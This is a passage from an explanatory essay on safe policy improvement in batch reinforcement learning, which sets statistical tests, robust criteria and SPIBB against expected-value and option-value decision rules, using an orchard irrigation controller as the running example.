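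The extra caution requires more data. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, 50 trajectories were never enough to certify a change using the concentration bound. Improvements could be certified with 900, or with 400 when the researchers mixed the new policy with the old. The bootstrap needed the fewest trajectories, but Thomas and colleagues call both the bootstrap and t-test versions "semi-safe" because their guarantees hold only approximately.

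Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, build this test into a planner for automated vehicles. They set aside part of the recorded driving, compute a bootstrap bound on the candidate's performance, and replace the current policy only if the bound is at least as high as the current policy's estimated performance. As a further check, the learned policy takes control only when it does better than a hand-written driving policy. They describe the result as "monotonic performance enhancement", which is a little too strong because the bootstrap bound is approximate, the current policy's performance is itself an estimate, and even an exact test would sometimes accept a worse policy.

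The 5% limits how often a bad candidate passes, which is different from the share of passing policies that are bad. Suppose engineers at various companies test 100 candidates, of which 90 are slightly worse than their baselines and 10 are better, and the better ones pass half the time. About 5 good policies go into service, along with up to 4.5 bad ones. Candidates that are much worse than the baseline would rarely pass, so the damage should be limited, but an operator can't conclude from a pass that the new policy has a 95% chance of being an improvement.

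### The worst case over plausible environments

The 2015 procedure accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. Petrik and colleagues object that this wastes information when some states have much better data than others. A candidate might save water on mild nights, which have thousands of records, but be risky on hot nights, which have few. The manufacturer would like to adopt the changes for mild nights without those for hot nights.

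They start from a model of the environment, estimated from the data, and an error limit for each action in each state. If the model gives a 60% chance that the soil will be dry tomorrow and a 40% chance that it will be moist, and the limit on the summed difference is 0.2, the true chance of dry soil could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. All the environments that respect every such limit form a set Ξ. Petrik and colleagues show how to choose the limits so that the true environment lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ. They then look for the policy that

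maximises, over all π, the minimum over M in Ξ of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)].

For each policy, the method computes the gain over the baseline in every plausible environment and takes the smallest. It then chooses the policy whose smallest gain is largest. A policy's smallest gain is its robust baseline regret with the sign reversed.

The order of the steps matters a lot. An engineer could instead compare the candidate's lowest plausible return with the baseline's highest, but Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this fails badly. In an orchard version of it, the candidate takes a slightly better action on mild nights, and both policies then face the same soil, whose drainage nobody knows.

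| Plausible environment | Baseline's return | Candidate's return | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil drains slowly | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Soil drains fast | −10 | −9 | 1 |

The candidate's return is 1 higher than the baseline's whichever way the soil drains. But the separate comparison sets the candidate's worst return, −9, against the baseline's best, 10, so the candidate fails. The baseline would fail the same comparison with itself, because its worst return is −10 and its best is 10. If the engineer instead compares the two policies in the same environment, the shared uncertainty cancels and the candidate's guaranteed gain is 1.

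Thomas and colleagues avoid the most extreme version of this mistake because they compare the candidate's lower bound with one fixed level instead of the baseline's best case. But if they estimated that level from data, it may be wrong. *Policy Learning with Abstention* directly computes a lower bound on the difference between the two policies. It covers choices between two actions and lets the learned policy abstain where it does not clearly favor either action, then uses the baseline's choice in those cases. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the rate of wrong approvals stayed at or below 5%.

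Petrik and colleagues' formulation selects the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across plausible environments. The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every environment, so this maximum can never be negative. If every alternative does worse than the baseline in at least one plausible environment, the baseline is the best choice.

Sometimes the best policy randomizes between actions. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline if the soil drains slowly and nothing if it drains fast, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected gain of 0.5 in both environments. Petrik and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a search limited to policies that don't randomize can miss every guaranteed improvement.

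Petrik and colleagues prove that solving for this criterion exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Their practical algorithm assumes that the model is exactly right about the baseline's own actions. They argue that this is reasonable because the baseline usually produced the data and errors often affect both policies alike. Laroche and colleagues call the assumption "hazardous", and it does look doubtful for states that the baseline seldom reaches.

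The other drawback is that an operator who uses this criterion bases the decision on the worst environment in Ξ, even if it is very unlikely. That environment may combine fast drainage in one state, unusual heat in the next and a bad forecast in a third, each unfavourable to the candidate and at the limit of what the data allow.

### Copying the baseline where the data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues, is the best-known method in this literature. It avoids both the separate test and the hard optimisation. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and is unrelated to the bootstrap bound. The engineer counts how often each action appears in the data for each state and chooses a threshold, N∧. Where the count is below the threshold, the new policy must take the action with the same probability as the baseline. Elsewhere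 the algorithm can change the probabilities freely.

The 2018 version of the paper illustrates this with one state and four actions, of which only actions 2 and 3 have enough records. The last two columns show variants of the method.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant that may lower rare actions | Variant that drops rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
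| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

SPIBB first copies the baseline probabilities of 0.1 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 4. The remaining 0.7 all goes to action 3, the better of the two well-recorded actions. Action 4 has the highest estimate, so an ordinary algorithm would always choose it. SPIBB leaves it at 0.2 because choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to favor overestimates when, as here, the estimate is based on only a handful of records.

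Moving a probability of 0.4 from action 2 to action 3, both of which the logs cover well, raises the estimated value of the state from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0. The algorithm makes the same kind of adjustment in every state, recalculates the values because they depend on what the policy will do later, and repeats until nothing changes.

Copying the baseline can also preserve its faults. An action may be rare in the logs because it is a poor choice that the baseline mostly avoids, or because the baseline takes it only during occasional random exploration. In either case, SPIBB keeps taking it at the baseline's rate. One variant therefore lets the algorithm lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. In the example, the probability of action 1 then drops to zero and the estimated value reaches 3.2. Another variant drops all rarely recorded actions, which excludes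 action 4 and brings the estimate back to 3.0. Laroche and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the version that copies the baseline, and report that dropping rare actions was often unsafe.

The guarantee is Theorem 2 in the 2019 version. Let π_new be the policy that SPIBB returns, M* the true environment and M̂ the model estimated from the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π_new, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ,

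where

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N∧) × log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)] − [ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)].

V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return, |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The square-root term allows for errors in the model. It halves when the threshold N∧ quadruples, but a higher threshold also forces the policy to copy the baseline on more state-action pairs. The factor 2^|X| makes the logarithm grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, so ten times as many states require a threshold about ten times as high for the same margin.

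The last bracket is the model's predicted improvement. It cannot be negative, because the algorithm can always choose the baseline. If the predicted improvement exceeds the allowance for errors, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real gain. Otherwise the theorem allows a loss of up to ζ, which can be too large for the guarantee to be useful unless the threshold is very high.

According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, engineers typically set N∧ and δ and calculate the tolerance from them. An operator that starts from the shortfall it can accept must instead calculate the threshold N∧ from that shortfall, and the result may allow almost no changes to the policy.

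The theorem also requires that the baseline generated the data and that the algorithm be given the baseline's probabilities. Both conditions are easy to meet when the baseline is a program, but much harder when it is the habits of a few hundred growers or doctors. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, defend the requirement by arguing that most such data come from an earlier automated system.

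The same paper criticises the threshold itself. If N∧ is 100, an action with 99 records is off limits and an action with 100 is completely free, though the evidence for them is almost the same. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with an error budget in each state:

Σ e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε.

The sum runs over the actions, and e(x, a) is larger for actions with fewer records. In the four-action example, if e is 1 for actions 1 and 4 and 0.25 for actions 2 and 3, and the budget ε is 0.3, then moving the 0.4 probability from action 2 to action 3 uses 0.2 of the budget. The remaining 0.1 allows the algorithm to move 0.08 from action 1 to action 3. The new probabilities are 0.02, 0, 0.78 and 0.2, with an estimated value of 3.16. With a larger budget, the algorithm would also begin to raise the probability of action 4, which SPIBB never allows. Nadjahi and colleagues prove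 guarantees for this version too, but under further conditions, such as an assumption about how uncertainty carries over from one state to the next.

### Why keeping the baseline is a valid answer

An algorithm that always returns a new policy cannot meet any of these guarantees. If the logs are empty, any new policy would do worse than the baseline in some possible environment, and there would be no data to rule that environment out. An algorithm can keep the risk below 5% in every environment only if it can return no new policy.

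Each method has its own way of falling back to the baseline policy. The held-out test can return "No Solution Found", in which case the operator keeps the current policy. The worst-case criterion selects the baseline whenever no other policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. SPIBB always permits the baseline, and permits no other policy if every action in every state falls below the threshold.

SPIBB would also return the baseline unchanged on the orchard logs, because the replacement rule always waters the same amount in the same conditions. Every other amount has a count of zero, so SPIBB gives it the baseline's probability, which is also zero.

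Keeping the baseline does not imply that the baseline is better. In the example with 400 held-out trajectories, the candidate failed the test even though its estimated gain on those trajectories was slightly positive (+0.03). The failure shows only that the evidence fell short of a standard the operator had set in advance.

The worst-case criterion and SPIBB can also produce partial updates. Either might change how the controller waters on mild nights and leave hot nights alone. A company with one release a year could gain much more from a partial improvement than from a test that rejects the whole candidate because of one poorly recorded situation. Engineers can also use the record counts to see which situations they know too little about.

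### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these criteria compare expected returns, and a policy with a higher expected return can still be much worse for somebody. Suppose the baseline earns 0.80 in every orchard. The candidate earns 0.835 in 199 seasons out of 200, and in the other it kills the trees and earns nothing. Its average is about 0.831, which is 0.03 better, so it would pass with enough data. Across 2,000 orchards, it would destroy about ten a year. An operator who cares about this has to put a much larger penalty on dead trees in the reward, or set a separate limit on how often trees may die.

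The harm may also fall on one group. If 1,800 orchards on loam gain 0.05 each and 200 on sand lose 0.15, the average gain is again 0.03. The manufacturer could test each soil type separately, but a test set of 1,600 trajectories would contain only about 160 from sandy orchards. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin subtracted from the estimate would be about 0.065 for that group, versus about 0.02 for the whole set, so even a policy that helped sandy orchards might not pass there. The manufacturer can run this check only if it has recorded the soil type. The state in Ding and Du's controller consists of soil moisture and weather, so two orchards with different soils can have the same state.

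The guarantees also assume that the environment will keep behaving as it did when the data were collected. Thomas and colleagues say that theirs are only approximate if it changes, and that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. A manufacturer with one release a year can't do that. Its certificate is based on data from past seasons, but the policy has to run through the next one, which may bring a drought or a new pest. So the operators with the longest commitment periods have the most reason to want a guarantee, but also have to rely most heavily on this assumption.

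Finally, the certificate covers only what the reward measures. Ding and Du's reward depends on soil moisture and water use. A candidate could score higher by watering just enough to keep the soil within the permitted range, yet let salts build up around the roots that heavier watering would have washed away. More data would not reveal the problem, because every additional season would confirm that the candidate scores better on moisture and water use. The baseline may also cause problems that the reward doesn't measure, but growers have had years to notice those and complain. Some of the preference for an old policy probably rests on this experience, which none of the formal criteria includes.

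## The case for deciding by expected value over the commitment period

The candidate tested on 400 held-out trajectories failed the test with an estimated gain of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.025. If the engineers had no other reason to think it better or worse than the baseline, it has about an 88% chance of being better given those figures. Because it failed, the manufacturer runs what is probably the worse policy for another season. Many economists would call this a mistake. They would estimate what each policy will earn over the commitment period, subtract the cost of switching from the candidate's earnings, and install the policy with the higher total.

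### Choosing by the average

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, made this argument for health services that must decide whether to pay for a new treatment. He proposed that they adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate. For a new treatment compared with an old one, the incremental net benefit is

INB = v × Δe − Δc,

where Δe is the average extra health, Δc is the average extra cost, and v is the most the service will pay for one more unit of health. If a treatment adds 0.1 years of good health for an extra $4,000, and the service pays up to $50,000 for a year, the net benefit is $1,000 per patient.

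*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) restates Claxton's reasoning. The health service must use one of the treatments and cannot defer the choice. If it chooses wrongly, patients lose the difference in benefit between the two, whichever treatment it chose. It therefore doesn't matter which treatment is current practice. An advocate of strict tests can dispute either premise by arguing that the operator can wait or that some losses matter more than equal gains.

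The economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov reached a similar view of statistical tests in 2016. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts their objections that the theory of testing does not justify the customary error rates and that it covers only two treatments, when doctors often have more to choose from. Tetenov also objects that a test counts the same error whether a candidate costs growers a cent a day or kills their trees.

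### What a longer commitment changes

Write g for the candidate's gain per orchard per day and c for the cost of switching. With N orchards and a commitment period of T days, the expected-value rule is to install the candidate if

E[g] × N × T > c.

Lost customers and other after-effects of a bad season belong in the sum too, weighted by their probability.

The commitment length T multiplies gains and losses alike, so extending it cannot turn a positive expected gain into a negative one. A longer commitment also makes switching easier to justify, because the cost of the release is spread over more days. If a release to 2,000 orchards costs $200,000, the expected gain has to exceed $5 per orchard per day over 20 days, $0.50 over a 200-day season and $0.25 over two seasons.

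Deciding by expected value assumes that losing a second million dollars does no more harm than losing the first. A small manufacturer might survive a loss of $800,000 but go bankrupt at $1.6 million, so it would have good reason to fear a second season of the same bad policy. But the danger comes from the total loss relative to the firm's reserves, so using the policy in twice as many orchards for one season would be just as dangerous.

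### From an estimate to an expected gain

The rule requires an expected gain, which may differ from the estimate the engineers compute from the logs. They also need a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believed about the gain before they saw the data. Suppose the prior is normal, centred on zero, with standard deviation σ₀, and the estimate has standard error s. The expected gain is then the estimate multiplied by σ₀²/(σ₀² + s²). If c now stands for the switching cost per orchard per day, the manufacturer should switch when

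estimate > c × (1 + s²/σ₀²).

A significance test passes the candidate when the estimate exceeds A × s, where A is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, points out that the two rules' thresholds are different functions of s, so no choice of A makes them agree in general. With a switching cost of $0.20 and a prior standard deviation of $1, the thresholds are as follows.

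| Standard error | Switch by expected value if the estimate exceeds | Switch by the 5% test if the estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.40 | $1.65 |
| $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.82 |
| $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.16 |

In the last row, the test is the more lenient of the two, and would pass a candidate whose estimated gain of $0.18 is less than the cost of installing it. An engineer could avoid this by testing whether the gain exceeds the switching cost instead of zero, but that would widen the gap in the first two rows.

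The prior also affects how much an engineer overestimates the gain from the best-looking of many candidates. When ten candidates were all exactly as good as the baseline, the highest estimate averaged $1.54 a day above the truth. An engineer with a zero-centred prior, a prior standard deviation of $0.50 and a standard error of $1 would multiply that by 0.2 and expect a gain of $0.31. This is still too high, because the prior allowed for gains that weren't there. With a flat prior, which treats all gains as equally plausible, the engineer would have expected the whole $1.54. Deciding by expected value therefore makes the decision depend on the prior, but it doesn't require trusting the highest estimate.

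### The value of a trial that can be reversed

Long commitments do have a cost that the formula above leaves out, because it assumes that nobody learns anything after the decision.

Suppose a controller runs all year and a candidate policy's true gain is the same every week. The engineers don't know that gain, so they describe it by a normal distribution with mean m and a standard deviation of $1,000 a week. If m is −$200, installing the candidate for 52 weeks is worth −$10,400 on average, so nobody deciding by expected value would install it.

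Now suppose the manufacturer can install the candidate for one week, learn its true gain and restore the old policy at no cost. It will keep the candidate only if the gain is positive. Measured in standard deviations, the average weekly gain from then on is

E[max(X, 0)] = m × Φ(m) + φ(m),

where X is the true gain, Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m, and φ(m) is the height of the normal curve at m. For m = −0.2 this comes to 0.307, or $307 a week. The trial loses an average of $200 in its first week and then earns 51 × $307, for a total of about $15,450.

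The candidate and the uncertainty are the same in both cases. The candidate has a 42% chance of being better than the baseline, and the trial lets the manufacturer benefit if it is better while limiting any loss to one week. Committing for the full year removes that protection because the manufacturer can't stop if the candidate turns out to be worse. This is probably the soundest part of Laroche and colleagues' complaint that the commitment on each trial is too strong.

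The trial would still break even if restoring the old policy cost nearly $35,000. If restoring it is free, the trial pays for itself even when a week of results removes only about 2% of the variance in the engineers' beliefs about the gain.

### The value of waiting

If the manufacturer cannot reverse an installation, it may still be able to postpone one. Suppose m is +$200, so the candidate already looks worth installing and committing now is worth $10,400. If the manufacturer instead keeps the baseline for 13 weeks, it can learn the candidate's true gain from a study elsewhere and install it for the remaining 39 weeks only if the gain is positive. The average weekly gain is then $507, or about $19,800 over 39 weeks, which is almost twice the value of committing now.

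The delay gives up 13 weeks of expected gain, or $2,600, but it lets the manufacturer avoid the loss if the candidate turns out to be worse, and that is worth about $12,000. Committing at once is better only when m is above about $550, and at that threshold the candidate has a 29% chance of being harmful. So the option to wait can justify rejecting a candidate with a positive expected gain, but in this example it doesn't justify requiring 95% confidence.

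Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Later discoveries about the land's value can affect the decision only if the developer has not yet built. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delay the quasi-option value, and says it exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present.

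Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, traces a similar concept in investment theory to work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, works out how the two are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the operator waits. In the controller example it is $12,000, which overstates the benefit of waiting because it leaves out the $2,600 lost to delay. The Dixit–Pindyck value subtracts that loss, so it measures the operator's overall gain from keeping the decision open, which is about $9,400.

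The third condition is a problem for batch reinforcement learning. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that in an all-or-nothing choice, this option value cannot exceed the value of the information. Another 13 weeks of logs from the weather-based replacement rule would add no information about a candidate that halves the water, so a manufacturer with no other source of evidence would lose $2,600 by waiting and gain nothing. Keeping the baseline to wait for better data makes sense only if someone is collecting data about the candidate.

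Waiting for more data can be worthwhile even if the data aren't conclusive. In the example with m at $200, a 13-week wait breaks even when it removes about 13% of the variance in the engineers' beliefs. A few trial orchards might be enough to do that. But a manufacturer that can release software only once a year can't choose to wait just 13 weeks, so it must weigh what it would learn against a whole season's expected gain.

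### How health economists decide when to wait

Claxton's premise that the decision cannot be deferred is often false, and his later work drops it. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, conclude that positive expected value is necessary but not sufficient for outright approval. They give a health service four options: approve the treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues, or allow it only within a research study until the results are available.

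The choice depends partly on costs that the service can't recover if it changes its mind. Suppose a hospital buys a machine that should last ten years, and the appraisal divides the price equally among the patients it will treat over those years. If the service withdraws approval after three years, seven-tenths of the price has been assigned to patients who will never use the machine. A treatment can therefore have a positive expected value over ten years and still be a poor choice for approval the year before a major trial reports. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, an earlier paper by the same group (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011), finds that a drug's price must be lower to justify approving it now than to give it a positive expected value. If the benefits are uncertain enough or the possible harms serious enough, waiting may be better even when the drug is free.

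The same framework can also justify approving a treatment at an expected loss. Some evidence, such as the rate of rare side effects, may only become available once many people use a treatment. Claxton and colleagues would then approve a treatment that looks slightly worse than the existing one, provided that the value of the research, minus its cost, exceeds the losses to patients in the meantime. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the one-week trial with a negative m.

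*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* gives a formula that covers both waiting and trying. In words, the net value of collecting more data is

value earned while collecting + expected value of the best choice afterwards − value of the best choice now − cost of the data.

For the 13-week wait, this is $0 + $19,800 − $10,400, or about $9,400 before paying for the study. For the one-week trial, it is −$200 + $15,650 − $0, or about $15,450. An operator can use the formula to compare a trial, a delay and an immediate decision if it states its beliefs about the candidate.

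*Putting the substance in substantial evidence* analyzes a hypothetical treatment for which further research would take two years. The health service is unsure whether the treatment is better than standard care and may choose the wrong one, so each patient loses an expected 0.192 years of good health. Research would reduce that loss to 0.105 years. The 5,000 patients treated in the ten years after the results would gain about 435 years in total. Patients would lose 127.4 years to the delay, leaving a net gain of about 308 years.

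Delay is less attractive if the service can approve the treatment while the research continues and withdraw it if the results are bad. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that any cost of reversing an early approval reduces the value of the data, and that a large avoidable cost can favour waiting. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, these costs include changing clinical guidelines and moving patients to another treatment. An approval may also be hard to reverse in practice even when the rules allow it. In 2011 Claxton and colleagues reported that NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, could not credibly threaten to withdraw a treatment just because its manufacturer had failed to do the promised research.

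### The weight on losses behind a 95% rule

Suppose now that nobody can wait or reverse the decision, and the manufacturer installs a candidate only if it is at least 95% likely to be better than the baseline. If the standard deviation of the gain is $1,000 a week, a candidate that just passes has an expected gain of $1,645 a week, which is $1,666 from possible gains minus $21 from possible losses, both weighted by probability.

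A manufacturer that is indifferent about this candidate must be treating each dollar of loss as if it were about $80, since 1,666/21 is roughly 80. This weight is much larger than 19, the ratio of 95% to 5%, because it also accounts for the size of the gains and losses. When a candidate is 95% likely to be better, the losses in the remaining 5% tend to be small, so they need a much larger weight to offset the gains.

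Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, compares strict tests with minimax regret, a criterion that needs no prior and selects the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) defines regret as an expected loss, the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by the loss from that choice. If a candidate is truly $100 worse and the rule approves it 5% of the time, the regret is $5.

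If the operator weights gains and losses equally, the minimax-regret rule is to accept any candidate with a positive estimate, which is the same as a one-sided test at the 50% level. A 5% test is optimal under this criterion only if the operator weights losses about 102 times as heavily as gains. That weight is the ratio of the test's largest regret from rejecting good candidates to its largest regret from accepting bad ones. The first is greatest when the true gain is about 1.45 standard errors. The test rejects such a candidate about 58% of the time, for a regret of 0.84 standard errors. The second is greatest when the true loss is about 0.42 standard errors. The test accepts such a candidate about 2% of the time, for a regret of 0.0082 standard errors.

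The figure of 80 comes from averaging over what the operator believes, while Tetenov's comes from assuming the worst possible truth for each kind of error. The two figures are still close, and the two methods also give similar results for milder weights. If losses count three times as much as gains, Tetenov's criterion gives a 34% test, and the calculation from beliefs allows a 33% chance of harm. Under his criterion, a 1% test corresponds to counting losses 970 times as much as gains.

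The option to wait has the same effect as giving losses more weight than gains. Suppose an operator counts a dollar of loss the same as a dollar of gain, and waiting w weeks out of 52 reveals the true gain. The operator should then commit immediately only if the average gain is at least 52/w times the average loss.

| Wait needed to learn the true gain | Equivalent weight on losses | Commit now if the expected weekly gain exceeds | Chance of harm at that point |
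|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 2 | $276 | 39% |
| 13 weeks | 4 | $550 | 29% |
| 4 weeks | 13 | $1,000 | 16% |
| 1 week | 52 | $1,500 | 7% |
| About 4½ days | 80 | $1,645 | 5% |

An operator who could settle the question in under a week would therefore be right to demand about 95% confidence before committing for a year. An orchard operator is unlikely to be able to do so, because a fair test there takes about two seasons. The strict rule is easiest to defend when evidence about the candidate comes quickly, whereas Laroche and colleagues give slow evidence as a reason for caution.

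*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* applies a model of this kind to the approval of new crops. Under assumptions the paper describes as reasonable, about 67 cents of additional expected cost from early adoption is enough to justify losing each additional dollar of benefit to delay. This is a much milder preference for waiting than a weight of 80, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

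Minimax regret gives little support to either side in batch reinforcement learning. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) studies a simplified problem with no sequence of states, in which an algorithm picks one action from a fixed set of records. A pessimistic algorithm scores each action by its estimated value minus an allowance for uncertainty, an optimistic one adds the allowance, and a greedy one ignores it. For suitable sizes of allowance, all three come within a factor of about √log(kn) of the lowest possible worst-case regret, where k is the number of actions and n the number of records. The paper concludes that this criterion is too weak to choose between them. It proposes another that gives more weight to problems where the best action's value is easy to estimate, and pessimism does better by that criterion. Which approach looks best therefore depends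 on which environments the operator most wants to do well in.

### When losses deserve the extra weight

Advocates of strict tests can accept this arithmetic and still argue that some harms deserve a weight of 80 or more. Many doctors think it is worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. An ordinary reward can't reflect this distinction because it records what happened to the patient, not what would have happened under the other treatment. Limiting the probability of harm is a rough way to account for this distinction.

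For most harms, though, an operator can weight the harm directly in the reward, for instance with a large penalty for dead trees, and then maximise expected value. A 95% rule is equally strict with a candidate that might waste a little water and one that might kill trees, so it is probably too strict for the first and may be too lenient for the second.

The weight on losses also depends on whose gains and losses the manufacturer counts. In the earlier example, a bad season costs growers $1.2 million and drives away customers who pay the manufacturer $100,000 a year. If those customers stay away for ten years, the total loss is $2.2 million, compared with a gain of $1.2 million from a good season, which gives a weight of about 1.8. But if the manufacturer counts only its own revenue, and healthier trees bring in no new customers, there is no gain to set against the loss and no finite weight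 is large enough. A company may therefore prefer a strict test for commercial reasons even when a looser one would be better for its customers.

A second reply is that expected values depend on a prior, and operators may not trust anyone's. Suppose the estimated gain is $400 a week with a standard error of $1,000. An engineer whose prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $500 expects a gain of $80. A colleague whose prior has the same standard deviation but is centred on a loss of $500, because she thinks most new policies are about that much worse than the baseline, expects a loss of $320. They disagree about whether to install the candidate even though they have the same data. They can agree on a strict test beforehand, and an engineer who wants a candidate approved can't get it through by adopting a more optimistic prior.

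Minimax regret does not need a prior, but in its symmetric version the decision depends on whether a noisy estimate falls just above or just below zero. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) objects that average regret is too sensitive to chance variation of this kind. A rule that always loses $1 and one that loses $10 a tenth of the time have the same average regret, but the second has ten times the mean square regret. A rule that minimises mean square regret gives the new treatment to only a fraction of the population, and to a larger fraction when the evidence is stronger. The manufacturer might install a promising candidate in 70% of its orchards, if its software allows that.

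*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) defends strict tests without assuming that losses matter more than equal gains. The person who proposes an innovation often knows more about it than the regulator and profits from approval even if it doesn't work. They will pay for a trial only if the profit multiplied by the chance of approval exceeds the trial's cost. A regulator can therefore discourage useless proposals by keeping their chance of approval below the ratio of the trial's cost to the profit.

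*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) estimates that final-stage trials for an average drug cost $119.2 million and that approval brings a profit of about $802 million, which gives a test level of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the level would be 2.7%. The usual 5% is between the two, though Tetenov had no figures for individual drugs and calculated both levels from averages.

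The same calculation could apply inside a company. If a team can train and test another candidate for $10,000 and would earn $200,000 in bonuses for a release, the calculation gives a test at the 5% level. As training gets cheaper, the test has to become stricter. But the argument works best when the proposer knows that the candidate is bad, and engineers usually don't. Their employer can also reward them for how a policy performs after release, which would remove much of the problem without rejecting good candidates.

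Tetenov shows that, even with these incentives, a regulator who has a prior and maximises expected value would always set a lower bar than the fully deterrent test. The lower bar lets some slightly harmful proposals through but gives all the good ones a better chance of passing. The two bars converge only as the share of bad proposals approaches 100%. That share is hard to discover where a strict test is already in force, because nobody sees the proposals it deterred.

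## The case for accepting some risk in order to learn over several deployments

A manufacturer that keeps the weather-based replacement rule for another year learns nothing more about halving the water on hot nights, so a candidate policy that halves it will fail again next year, and this can go on indefinitely. Laroche and Tachet des Combes call the study of single updates "greedily myopic" because it ignores how today's policy affects later batches of data. They would accept some risk in the early rounds if it leads to better-informed updates later.

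### How this year's policy affects next year's test

The problem is milder if the baseline sometimes varies its actions. Suppose, as in the earlier reweighting example, that the baseline halves the water on one hot night in ten and a season has three hot nights. The weights on the recorded seasons have a variance of 0.37 for a timid candidate that halves the water on two hot nights in ten, and 20.4 for a bold candidate that halves it on five in ten. The engineers therefore need roughly 50 times as many seasons to estimate the bold candidate's return equally well.

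If the manufacturer runs the timid candidate for a year, the variance for the bold candidate falls to 2.8, so a fair test of it takes about a seventh as many seasons. The timid candidate might therefore be worth installing even if it is no better than the baseline.

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, identify this as a general weakness of methods that certify and deploy one policy per round. Such methods tend to approve candidates that resemble the current policy, because those have the most precise estimates. Cohen and colleagues instead propose deploying several certified policies at once and splitting the data collection equally between them. On average, the estimates are no more precise than with one policy chosen at random, but their precision varies less across candidates, so a candidate unlike the current policy is more likely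 to pass.

In each round, the algorithm trains one candidate on all the training data and the others on random resamples of it. It then tests each candidate on separate data at the 5% level, with a correction for testing several at once, and deploys all that pass. If none pass, the current policies stay in service.

Cohen and colleagues compared this with the same procedure limited to one policy per round. The main task was to cross a four-by-four grid in as few steps as possible. With 40 trajectories per round, the diverse version took an average of 16 rounds to certify an optimal policy, and the single-policy version took 22. The diverse version succeeded in all 50 runs, while the single-policy version failed in five. Policies that should have failed passed well under 5% of the time.

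The advantage in total return was smaller on two standard control tasks, about 5% and 3%, compared with 12% on the grid. In those two tasks, each candidate was a mixture with 90% of its weight on an older policy, so the candidates could not differ much. The method also needs a starting policy that sometimes takes the actions in question, but the manufacturer's actual replacement rule never takes them.

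### Users who return and users who leave

So far the policy has affected only what the data contain. In the model of Laroche and Tachet des Combes, it also affects how much data there is, because dissatisfied users leave. The model repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on all the data collected so far.
2. Enrol users for the next round, in numbers that depend on how earlier users fared.
3. Run the policy with those users and record the results.

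To analyse this, they assume that each user brings some number of users to the next round. The number is zero if the user leaves, one if the user returns alone, and two if the user returns with a friend. It depends only on the user's own latest experience. If g is the average for a round, the number of users after B rounds is

n_B = n₀ × g₀ × g₁ × … × g_(B−1).

They also assume that the policy eventually settles down, so that g approaches a fixed expected value. Under their Theorem 1, if that value is 1 or less, the service eventually loses all its users, unless every user brings exactly one. If the value is above 1, the service has some chance of growing geometrically and otherwise dies out.

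A small difference in g therefore has a large effect over many rounds. A service that starts with 10,000 users and has a growth factor of 0.95 has about 690 left after 52 rounds. At 1.05, it has about 126,000. Total return also grows geometrically, but it can be positive or negative, so a service that loses money on each user loses more as it gains users.

For an operator who cares more about proportional gains than absolute ones, Laroche and Tachet des Combes say the service should first be profitable per user, then likely to survive and grow, and only then as good as possible. These goals usually align, but a product can be so good that customers never need another, and some failing systems have attracted users because their failures were entertaining.

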